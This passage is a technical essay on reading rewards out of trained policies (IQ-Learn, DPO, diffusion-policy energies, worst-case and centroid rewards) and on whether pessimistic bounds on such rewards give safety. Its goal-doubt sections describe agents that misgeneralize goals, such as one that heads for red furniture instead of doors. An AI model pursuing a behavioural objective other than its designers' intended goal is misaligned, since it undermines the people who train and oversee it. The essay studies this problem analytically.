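# Reading a reward out of a trained policy in order to be pessimistic about it

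## Policies, rewards and pessimism

Reinforcement learning methods use a numerical reward to train a system to make decisions. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt. A policy is enough to choose actions, but it usually contains no explicit record of the reward used to train it.

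That absence makes it harder to use a precaution called pessimism. When estimates of how good each action is are uncertain, pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound instead of the one with the highest best guess. This requires a quantity to bound. A reward model (a separate network that scores outputs) supplies one, but many language models come out of training without a reward model. For example, direct preference optimization, a popular way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, does not train one.

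Some methods reconstruct a reward from the policy itself. Inverse soft-Q learning infers it from the probabilities of actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers it from samples of behaviour. In direct preference optimization, one can compute a reward from the ratio of the model's probabilities after training to those before it. One can put a lower bound on an extracted reward as on any other, but it is less clear that this protects anybody, because the reward comes from the policy, and doubt about the policy's goal is often the reason for wanting caution.

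### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward.

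The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to an office, where the robot drops off a parcel for a reward of 1 and the run ends. The right corridor gives no immediate reward but leads to a storeroom, where the only possible action, unloading, gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of going left is 1 and that of going right is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The value of the junction is 1.4 under a policy that takes each corridor half the time, and 1.8 under the best policy, which always goes right.

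Work on language models mostly uses a simplified version of this setting. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Nothing follows the response, so its Q-value equals its reward.

### Two training objectives

The plain objective is to maximise expected return. A policy that does this exactly reveals little about the reward, since the robot goes right whether unloading is worth 1.2 or 1,000. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an optimal agent in the plain setting will typically use one action per state, and that this action does not vary smoothly with the reward. Policies trained on either of two modified objectives reveal more about the reward, and the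 extraction methods depend on one or the other.

One of them adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The policy maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where H, the entropy, is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient λ sets how much this randomness is worth. The policy that maximises the sum is the soft-optimal policy,

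π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

with a Q-value that now counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. Better actions get more probability, and every action gets some. With λ = 1 the robot goes right 69% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it almost always does, and with λ = 10 the split is 52 to 48. The probabilities therefore depend on how much better one action is than another, and inverse soft-Q learning runs this relation in reverse.

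The other objective, which is the usual one for language models, subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before preference training. In the notation of Barla and colleagues, training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β KL(π, π_ref).

KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between their probability under the trained policy and under the reference. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference made improbable. A high β keeps the model close to its starting point, which preserves useful properties it acquired earlier. This objective also has an exact solution, in which the trained policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference gives response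 A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Training raises B to 23% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 0.25. Taking logarithms of the solution gives the log-ratio reward, β times the log of the probability ratio, which equals the original reward up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

The two objectives are closely related. In the single-step setting, if the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant.

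Both solutions describe the exact optimum, but real training stops short of it. The reversed formula still returns the reward under which the resulting policy would be optimal, though this may not be the reward used to train it.

### Pessimism

Much of the theory of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm must learn from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples of fields where experimenting on people could do harm. An algorithm that is free to experiment is usually optimistic. It raises its estimates where data are thin so that it will explore there and learn, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An offline algorithm cannot explore, so inflated estimates only add risk, and pessimistic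 algorithms lower their estimates where data are thin.

Barla and colleagues compare two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but much wider uncertainty, and think it more reasonable to take the other. For example, if action A succeeded in 13 of 25 recorded trials and action B in 1,250 of 2,500, the estimates are 0.52 and 0.50, and a rule that compares only the estimates picks A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials can stray from the true mean, gives a margin at 95% confidence of 0.27 for A and 0.03 for B. The lower bounds are then 0.25 and 0.47, so a pessimistic rule picks B. The general rule in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) is to pick the action with the highest r̂(a) − b(a), where r̂(a) is the estimated reward and b(a) is a penalty that shrinks as the record contains more trials of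 that action.

If every lower bound is valid, the true reward of the chosen action is at least its own lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, because the rule picks the highest one. So the loss from choosing pessimistically is at most the gap between the best action's true reward and its lower bound. Jiang and Xie contrast this with choosing by the raw estimate, where the guarantee has to allow for the worst error across *all* the actions. A barely tested action can win on the raw estimate by luck, and with many candidates, one of them probably did get lucky. This is one source of over-optimization, in which gains on an estimated reward stop being gains on the real one.

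Jiang and Xie also describe a way to build a lower bound without a penalty. It keeps every candidate value function that fits the data acceptably and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns to it. The same idea applies to rewards, with each policy scored by its worst case over a set of candidate rewards.

Pessimism can mean missing excellent actions that nobody happened to try. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) includes the case of a record made by someone who seldom chose the good actions. The uncertain actions are then the good ones, and optimism may do better. Pessimism is still often worthwhile for a system whose errors have serious consequences.

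The argument needs the bound to be valid, meaning that it lies below the true quantity. In the offline setting, there is little dispute about what the true quantity is, because the record contains actual rewards and the only problem is that there are too few of them. With an extracted reward, it is an open question which quantity the bound should lie below.

### What a lower bound might cover

An extracted reward can be subject to three kinds of doubt: sampling error, ambiguity and goal doubt. A bound that covers one may not cover the others, so we have to check which one each extraction method's bound covers.

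Sampling error comes from having too little data, as in the example of the 25 trials, and more trials of the right kind reduce it. It can enter an extracted reward at two points. The policy may have learned from a small set of preference labels, so that its probabilities already include the labels' noise. Someone may also have to estimate the policy from its rollouts, which are samples of its behaviour. Cao and colleagues use the simplest estimator for this, the fraction of visits to a state on which the policy took a given action, and it converges to the true probability as observations accumulate. A margin for this second kind of noise does not allow for the first. An analyst could sample a policy a million times and know its probabilities almost perfectly, even if the policy was trained on 50 unreliable labels.

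Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and even unlimited observation of that behaviour in the same environment does not separate them. Some of these rewards are degenerate. If a policy simply maximises return, a constant reward is consistent with anything it does, because it makes every action optimal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can arguably assign an objective even to a bottle cap, namely behaving like a bottle cap, although it does not optimise anything.

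Other alternative rewards are sensible, and these are the troublesome ones. If the robot earns 1.8 on entering the right corridor and nothing for unloading, both Q-values at the junction stay the same, and so do the ordinary optimal policy and the soft-optimal policy. But if the storeroom is then moved, so that the right corridor is a dead end, the robot should go left under the original reward and keep entering the right corridor under the alternative. Cao and colleagues make the general point that predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment requires the specific reward, not just any reward that fits.

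*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, since someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Pessimism seems to require more. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves its optimal policies unchanged, but a penalty of 0.2 that would have changed the decision before may now make no difference. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common response to ambiguity is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. This hides the problem, because an error margin around that reward leaves out the rewards that the assumptions removed.

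Goal doubt is the possibility that the policy pursues something other than the intended reward, meaning what the designers or labellers want. The training reward, such as the output of a reward model, may capture the designers' wishes badly. Or the policy may learn a goal that merely coincided with the training reward on the training data, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses can happen even when all the feedback was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe such an agent as one that still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimise a different reward, which they call its behavioural objective. Pursuing the wrong goal differs from incompetence and has different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a biased reward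 model. A better model of the world would make the agent more competent, and could make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as the one that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. This definition is loose, since it leaves open how to choose between rewards that fit equally well. Perfectly extracting a reward from a policy would therefore return whatever the policy appears to be after. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the difference between this recovered reward and the designers' reward model the reward-result gap. It also lists an advantage of learning a reward model separately from the policy, which is that people can inspect the agent's objective apart from its behaviour. Reading the reward out of the policy loses this advantage, because the recovered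 reward depends on the policy's behaviour.

In a toy case from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour fits both "reach a door" and "reach something red" perfectly, so the reward is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues similarly compare goal misgeneralization to the unidentifiable rewards of inverse reinforcement learning. A worst-case score, which takes the lower of the two rewards, would offer some protection. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, reaching the furniture would score zero because the "reach a door" reward gives nothing for it.

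Now suppose the analyst collects more data, including runs in mazes with blue doors, and the agent heads for the furniture. The door reward no longer fits the data, so it drops out of the set. Sampling error and ambiguity have both decreased and the lower bound is tighter, and it now gives the furniture the maximum score.

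## Inverse soft-Q learning and what a policy fixes about its reward

Inverse soft-Q learning, usually called IQ-Learn, infers a soft-optimal policy's Q-values from its behaviour, and then infers a reward from the Q-values. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for imitation learning, in which an algorithm has recordings of an expert's states and actions but not the expert's reward. The expert could be a person, but in the experiments on standard benchmarks it was a trained policy, so the method was in effect reading a reward out of a policy's rollouts.

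### One function for both policy and reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, fits a policy to the expert's recorded choices and ignores where those choices lead. Garg and colleagues show the problem with this in a small environment where, half the time, chance sends the learner to a state that the single expert recording never visits. Cloning learns nothing about that state and scores about 54 out of 100. IQ-Learn also uses the transitions between states, so it finds the action that leads back to states the expert visited, and it scores 100.

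IQ-Learn starts from a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the problem is

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The two expectations are average rewards along the expert's path and the learner's path. H is the learner's entropy, and ψ is a regulariser, a penalty that rules out extreme rewards. The reward is chosen to favour the expert over the learner, while the learner is trained to do as well as it can on that reward. Methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) train two networks against each other, one for the reward and one for the learner, and the training is often unstable.

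Garg and colleagues train only a Q-function, because a Q-function already determines the other two. The policy is the softmax of the Q-values, which is the soft-optimal formula with λ set to 1. The reward follows from the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the second part leaves

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

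V(s) is the value of state s under the soft-optimal policy, including entropy bonuses. This step from Q to r is the inverse soft Bellman operator. For the delivery robot, the Q-values were 1.8 for entering the right corridor and 2 for unloading. The operator returns the original rewards, which are 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 for entering the corridor and 2 for unloading. Garg and colleagues prove that the operator is one-to-one. With γ below 1, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, and the operator recovers that reward from it.

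With the policy and the reward both written in terms of Q, the contest becomes a single maximisation:

max over Q: E_expert[φ(r_Q(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

r_Q is the reward that Q implies, and s₀ is a starting state. The function φ comes from the regulariser, and the usual choice, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), penalises large rewards. The first term is high when the expert's recorded actions have high implied rewards. V(s₀) is the best return any policy could achieve under the same reward, so subtracting it stops the optimiser from raising the reward everywhere. The objective has a single peak, and training needs no adversary. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the softmax may be impossible to compute exactly, so IQ-Learn adds a policy network to approximate it.

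After training, one reads out the reward by computing Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for an observed transition (s, a, s′). Averaging this over the possible next states gives r(s, a).

### How the recovered rewards compared with the real ones

IQ-Learn was a very strong imitation method for its time. With one demonstration on each of five simulated robots, it reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score, while GAIL reached about 4% on the hardest, a humanoid. But when Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) ran the official IQ-Learn code in *RIZE*, it fell short of the expert on the humanoid even with ten demonstrations.

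Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn's rewards by correlating them with the environment's own reward, which IQ-Learn never saw. They report correlations of 0.99 for CartPole (balancing a pole) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. On Hopper, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to the learner's, reached 0.72. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn also recovered similar rewards to an older inverse reinforcement learning method in less than a third of the time.

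These numbers are weaker evidence about pessimism than they might seem, because a Pearson correlation ignores the reward's scale, and the effect of a safety margin depends on that scale. The experts were also trained on the same rewards used for comparison and performed well on them, so the training reward and the behavioural objective agreed more or less by construction. The tests show that IQ-Learn can recover a reward when the policy pursues it, but they do not include a policy that had learned a different goal.

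A policy doesn't determine the size of its reward unless the entropy coefficient λ is known, so an analyst who has to choose λ partly sets the scale. If a policy takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their Q-values differ by λ log 4, which is 1.39 if λ = 1 and 0.014 if λ = 0.01. Garg and colleagues chose λ by what worked, using 0.01 for simulated robots and 0.0001 for Atari games.

### Many rewards for one policy

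Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy, assuming that λ, γ and the policy itself are known exactly. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes that policy soft-optimal, and v is its value function. Every reward that fits the policy has this form for some v.

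To check that such a reward works, suppose the value of each state s is v(s). The Q-value is then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Its softmax over actions is π, because v(s) is the same for every action and cancels. The value computed from these Q-values is v(s), as supposed.

So the policy fixes only the differences in Q-value between actions in the same state. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state's value. They describe the difficulty as having to "disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards". They add that many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume the probability of an action is proportional to exp(r(s, a)). This amounts to assuming that v is constant, or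 that the agent does not look ahead.

Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B. In A, it chooses to go to B with probability 0.8 and to stay with probability 0.2. B is absorbing, so the agent stays there forever and has no choices to make. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

Setting v to zero in both states gives the zero-value reward, which is log 0.8 = −0.22 for going, log 0.2 = −1.61 for staying, and 0 for each step in B.

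Now let v be 0 in A and 10 in B. The reward for going becomes −0.22 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22, the reward for staying remains −1.61, and the reward for each step in B is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Call this the destination reward, since it describes an agent that accepts a large penalty to reach somewhere it likes. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10, or 9 after one step of discounting, so going has a Q-value of −9.22 + 9 = −0.22. The Q-values in A are the same as under the zero-value reward, and so are the probabilities.

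The two rewards can lead to different behavior if the environment changes. Suppose that going now fails half the time, leaving the agent in A, and that the agent plans again. Under the zero-value reward, both states are still worth nothing, so a failed attempt is no worse than a successful one and the agent still goes with probability 0.8. Under the destination reward, every attempt has a reward of −9.22 but only half of them succeed. Solving the Bellman equation again gives Q-values of −8.13 for going and −8.43 for staying, so the agent goes with probability 0.57. An observer who had also seen the agent act in a second, suitably different environment could have predicted which of these would happen.

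Cao and colleagues relate this freedom to potential shaping, which adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to a reward for some function Υ of the state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in *every* environment. The terms in v have the same form, with Υ = −v, but the example's rewards still led to different behaviour because Ng's result concerns rewards that depend on the state actually reached. The destination reward gives −9.22 for going, whatever happens next, and this figure already includes an average over next states in the old environment. If the reward were instead −9.22 on arrival and −0.22 on a failed attempt, the agent would go with probability 0.8, as before.

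IQ-Learn's readout, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), depends on the state actually reached and is useless for this kind of prediction. When it is put into the Bellman equation for a new environment, the V(s′) terms cancel whatever the new transition probabilities are, and the old Q-function solves the equation. Planning with this reward therefore returns the old policy in any environment with the same states and actions. The version that averages over next states does produce new behaviour, but that behaviour depends on v. Garg and colleagues list their rewards' dependence on the environment's dynamics as a limitation, because it prevents simply reusing the rewards elsewhere.

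Shaping also affects how to interpret the 0.99 correlation on Hopper, which Garg and colleagues computed on whole-episode totals. Over an episode the shaping terms mostly cancel, because the amount subtracted from the reward on entering a state is added back on the next step, up to the discount. Two rewards that differ greatly from step to step can therefore have nearly the same episode totals.

### What settles the remaining numbers

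IQ-Learn nevertheless returns one reward, so something must pick v. When the method works from recordings alone, its objective with the usual regulariser reduces to

min over Q: −E_expert[log π_Q(a|s)] + (1/4α) E_expert[r_Q(s, a)²],

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q. The first term is just behavioural cloning. It does not change if one adds the same amount to all the Q-values in a state, so it gives no information about v. The second term chooses v, and it does so by preferring small rewards. (Garg and colleagues note that the whole expression matches the objective of conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method for offline reinforcement learning, with every reward set to zero.) When α is large the penalty is weak and serves as a tie-breaker. Out of all the rewards that fit the policy, it selects the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visited.

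Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, make the same kind of choice explicitly. They define the canonical least-squares reward as the compatible reward with the smallest mean square, and say that this selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. They average over the expert's long-run distribution of states. In the two-state example, that distribution puts all its weight on B, so the criterion leaves the rewards in A undetermined. Averaging over discounted visits from a start in A, as in the theory behind IQ-Learn, determines them.

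Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, for which Garg and colleagues offer a variant of their method and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the reward is identifiable. In the example this leaves one candidate, up to a constant. Each choice gives a different reward for the same policy:

| How v is chosen | Going | Staying | Each step in B | Probability of going | Same, if going fails half the time |
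|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-value reward | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Destination reward | −9.22 | −1.61 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Least squares, visits from A | 0.04 | −1.55 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reward depends on state only | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The least-squares and state-only assumptions are both reasonable and give similar forecasts here, but this agreement is not evidence for either assumption. If the agent has the destination reward, both forecasts are wrong.

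With the same demonstrations, changing the regulariser can change the reward even more directly. Once training with the usual penalty has converged, the recovered reward for a state and action equals 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit it. The reward is positive where the learner visits less often than the expert and negative where it visits more often. A penalty based on total variation, another measure of the difference between distributions, gives a reward that keeps only the sign of this gap and is no larger than one half.

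Later variants show the regulariser's role more clearly. According to Karimi and Ebadzadeh, LS-IQ, a least-squares successor from 2023, pulls the implied reward towards fixed targets of +1 on the expert's data and −1 on the learner's. They object that this treats all tasks and states alike. Their method, RIZE, lets the two targets move during training, and they prove that the implied reward ends up at a weighted average of them. RIZE was the only method in their comparison to match the expert on the humanoid. With ten demonstrations on Half-Cheetah and Ant, the implied rewards of the expert and the learner levelled off as the learner came to resemble the expert. The targets are meant to improve imitation, and they seem to help. But the level of the implied reward depends heavily on these targets, which have nothing to do with what the expert wanted, so a threshold like "avoid anything with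 a reward below zero" has no clear meaning.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that for tasks of fixed length and rewards of the form λ log π(a|s), inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, that is, to behavioural cloning. Such rewards, which include the zero-value reward, only rescale the policy's log-probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better when the analyst knows something about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few known features. For this linear case, the paper proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, in a measure that gives little weight to directions the data cannot distinguish. The extra information then comes from the choice of features.

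### Rewards from diffusion policies

All of this assumes that one can write down the probability of an action. Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action, and do not provide a probability directly. What such a policy learns is a denoising direction, which approximates the score, the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, point out that for a soft-optimal expert this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the Q-function:

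∇Q(s, a) = λ ∇ log π(a|s).

The value of the state does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to the action. Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, trains a network to output a single number, the energy, for each state and action, and uses the energy's gradient for denoising. This matters because an arbitrary set of denoising directions may not be the gradient of any function, and could imply that one action is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

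Despite the title, the energy gives the soft Q-function, up to an unknown amount for each state, and not the reward, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. If the assumptions hold, the energy ranks the actions within a state exactly, but it cannot compare one state with another. Ji and colleagues also warn that an offset that depends only on the state is not generally potential shaping and can change the best policy. In the two-state example, if we add a bonus of 1 per step in B to the zero-value reward and change nothing else, the probability of going rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

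To fix this, they centre the energy in each state by subtracting its average over 16 randomly drawn actions. They trained new agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks with several kinds of reward. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early, while those trained on the centred energy came close to agents that had a detailed hand-written reward. Combining the centred energy with a simple reward for success worked best. In a sensitivity test on one of the tasks, agents trained with the extracted reward succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same rate as the EnergyFlow policy itself.

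This is good evidence that the within-state preferences are useful for training, but weaker evidence that the centred energy is the expert's reward, since centring is one more convention. In the two-state example, centring with equal weight on the two actions gives 0.69 for going, −0.69 for staying and 0 in B. This adds 0.92 to the zero-value reward for every step the agent spends in A, which encourages it to linger, and an agent that plans with the centred reward goes only 56% of the time. The robot tasks did not show this problem, perhaps because the rankings within states were enough to guide the arm.

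EnergyFlow also shows that if the learned score is off by at most η everywhere, the energy difference between two actions in the same state is off by at most η times the distance between them. Subtracting this maximum error from the learned difference would give a pessimistic estimate, a lower bound on how much more the expert values one action than another in that state. The penalty would be larger for actions farther from the ones the policy prefers.

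### Error bars around a convention

Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in estimating a full reward. Their procedure estimates the expert's policy from a recording by maximum likelihood, multiplies the logarithm of the estimated probabilities by λ, and computes the corresponding least-squares reward. They prove that, with high probability, this reward is close to the true policy's least-squares reward, on average over the states and actions the expert visits. If the policy class has a fixed number of parameters and includes the expert's policy, the squared error shrinks roughly as one over the length of the recording, apart from logarithmic factors. The error can shrink much more slowly if the Q-function is known only to change smoothly with the state. With ten state variables and a limit only on how fast the Q-function changes, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much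 data, and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

These bounds require every action to have at least some minimum probability, because the logarithm changes quickly near zero. Suppose an action has a true probability of 0.002 and the data contain 1,000 visits to the state. The action could easily appear once or four times, and at λ = 1 the extracted rewards from those two counts differ by 1.39, as much as the rewards of actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the action never appears, the simple frequency estimate gives a reward of minus infinity. The rewards of rare actions are therefore the least certain, so pessimism about them makes sense as a guard against sampling error.

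The width of such an error bar does not reflect the choice of v, however. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has the destination reward, and an analyst records many runs from A and computes the least-squares reward. The estimate for going settles at 0.04 and its error bar narrows, but the agent's actual reward for going is −9.22. The lower end of the bar, which was supposed to lie below the actual reward, is then more than 9 above it.

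This does no harm in the original environment, because switching between the two rewards changes every policy's discounted return from A by the same amount, which leaves comparisons between policies unchanged. But if going starts to fail half the time, the analyst would predict with great confidence that the agent still goes 80% of the time, when it goes 57% of the time.

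## The worst case over every reward that fits a policy

That error bar failed because it surrounded a single reward, which a convention had picked from the many that fit the policy. A more direct proposal is to keep all of them, the feasible reward set, and judge each plan by the reward in the set under which it does worst. For a soft-optimal policy, the set contains one reward for each choice of the state values v.

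The usual measure for comparing policies is regret, which is the return a policy loses under a given reward compared with the best policy for that reward. The cautious choice is the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Raw return doesn't work for this comparison because subtracting a constant from a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so the set contains rewards that make every policy's return arbitrarily low.

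### Unlimited regret

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this criterion can fail completely when the environment changes. In the paper's example, an expert in a starting state always takes the first of three actions. In the original environment, the action doesn't affect where the expert ends up. In the new one, the first action keeps the agent in the starting state forever, while another action leads to a second state.

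One reward that fits the expert is zero in the starting state and k per step in the second state. Under this reward, all actions are equally good for the expert. In the new environment, an agent that always takes the first action misses out on k per step forever. Another reward that fits is k for taking the first action and k for any action in the second state. Under this reward, an agent that ever takes any action other than the first loses an amount proportional to k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has unlimited regret under some reward that fits, so the criterion cannot distinguish between policies.

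The same thing happens to the two-state agent that goes from A to B 80% of the time, once going starts to fail half the time. The rewards that fit this agent differ in D = v(B) − v(A), which is how much more the agent values being in B than in A. D is 0 for the zero-value reward and 10 for the destination reward. If D is 1,000, each attempt to go gets a reward of about −900, and each step in B gets 100. In the original environment, the penalty for going and the later benefit cancel, as before. When half the attempts fail, always going does about 800 worse than always staying. If D is −1,000, the signs reverse, and always staying does about 800 worse.

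An obvious fix is to limit the size of the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli earlier proposed considering only rewards between −1 and 1. They now say that it is unclear what bias these limits introduce, and that the worst case is hard to compute in general.

The two-state example shows how much the limits can matter. Suppose D can lie anywhere between −X and X, where X is large. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret then goes 15% of the time. If the limits are −X and 3X, it goes 6% of the time, and if they are −3X and X, it goes 35% of the time. Because X is large, these figures depend on the analyst's limits but not on the 80% that the analyst observed.

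### Averaging over the set

Lazzati and Metelli now recommend choosing the policy with the lowest *average* regret over the set. Return is linear in the reward, so this amounts to planning with the average reward, which they call the reward centroid.

The average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Their example has two states with two actions each, and so four deterministic policies. With a discount factor close to 1, one of these policies is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards, where an even split would give it a quarter. They therefore limit the state values and the advantages (an action's Q-value minus the value of its state) instead of the rewards, and prove that this gives equal weight to every policy the expert might have shown.

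For a soft-optimal policy, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to rescaling, which is the zero-value reward again. The terms in v average out because the limits on v are symmetric around zero. For a deterministic expert that maximises plain return, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visited and 0 for the other actions there.

Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the expert's real reward, if the assumed link between the expert's reward and behaviour is correct. This guarantee does not extend to a new environment, because the zero-value reward can give wrong forecasts there.

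Lazzati and Metelli tried their method on a 10-by-10 grid. In the second environment they reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right, and in some runs they also closed off certain cells. The resulting policies resembled the policy whose visits to states and actions came closest to the expert's. Both tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them, but the centroid weighted all visited cells equally, while the other policy gave more weight to those the expert visited most. The simulations show that the centroid leads to a kind of imitation, but they compare it with other imitation and do not score it on a reward the expert was known to have. Lazzati and Metelli also acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered log π(a|s) as a reward and found it could cause errors in new environments.

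### Guarantees relative to the demonstrator

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had kept the worst case finite in a different way in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Apprenticeship learning means learning to do a task about as well as a demonstrator, or better, without seeing the reward. Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features, for example a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The weights are unknown, but none is negative, so more of each feature is never worse. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that are worst for the learner. The learner's aim is to maximise

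min over weights w: return of the learner under w − return of the demonstrator under w.

Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.6 on speed and 0.3 on distance. A policy that scores 0.7 and 0.5 beats the demonstrator by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. A policy that scores 0.9 and 0.2 could be 0.1 worse, because the opponent can put all the weight on distance. The learner should therefore prefer the first policy.

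The learner can always copy the demonstrator, which makes the difference zero under any weights. So the best achievable worst case is never below zero, and the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator, apart from estimation error. This holds even if the demonstrator is bad at the task.

Suppose the opponent instead chooses from the feasible reward set. In the environment where the analyst observed the demonstrator, every reward in the set makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, so the most cautious policy is always to copy it. Copying gives zero improvement over the demonstrator and zero regret under every reward in the set, however large the rewards are. The unlimited regrets arise only when the environment changes.

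This is sensible advice if the demonstrator is a skilled driver, but useless if the demonstrator is the policy whose goal is in doubt. For the agent that heads for red furniture instead of blue doors, the best worst-case choice over the rewards that fit its behavior is to keep heading for the furniture.

Syed and Schapire's original game can improve on a bad demonstrator, because the features and the signs of their weights provide information that the demonstrator doesn't, but it does so very conservatively. Suppose a demonstrator driving a car scores 0.9 on speed and 0 on distance, and an alternative policy scores 0.89 and 0.5. Most people would rather ride with the alternative policy. But the opponent can put all the weight on speed, where the alternative is 0.01 worse, so out of these two the learner should copy the demonstrator.

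### Pessimism about thin data

Pessimism also has a more ordinary use in inverse reinforcement learning, when the analyst has a fixed dataset and does not know the environment's transition probabilities. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this case called Reward Learning with Pessimism.

They start from a formula for all the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal in a task with a fixed number of steps. One picks any value for each state at each step, and any penalty, zero or more, for each action that the expert never takes. The reward for an action is then

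value of the state − expected value of the next state − penalty, if the expert never takes the action.

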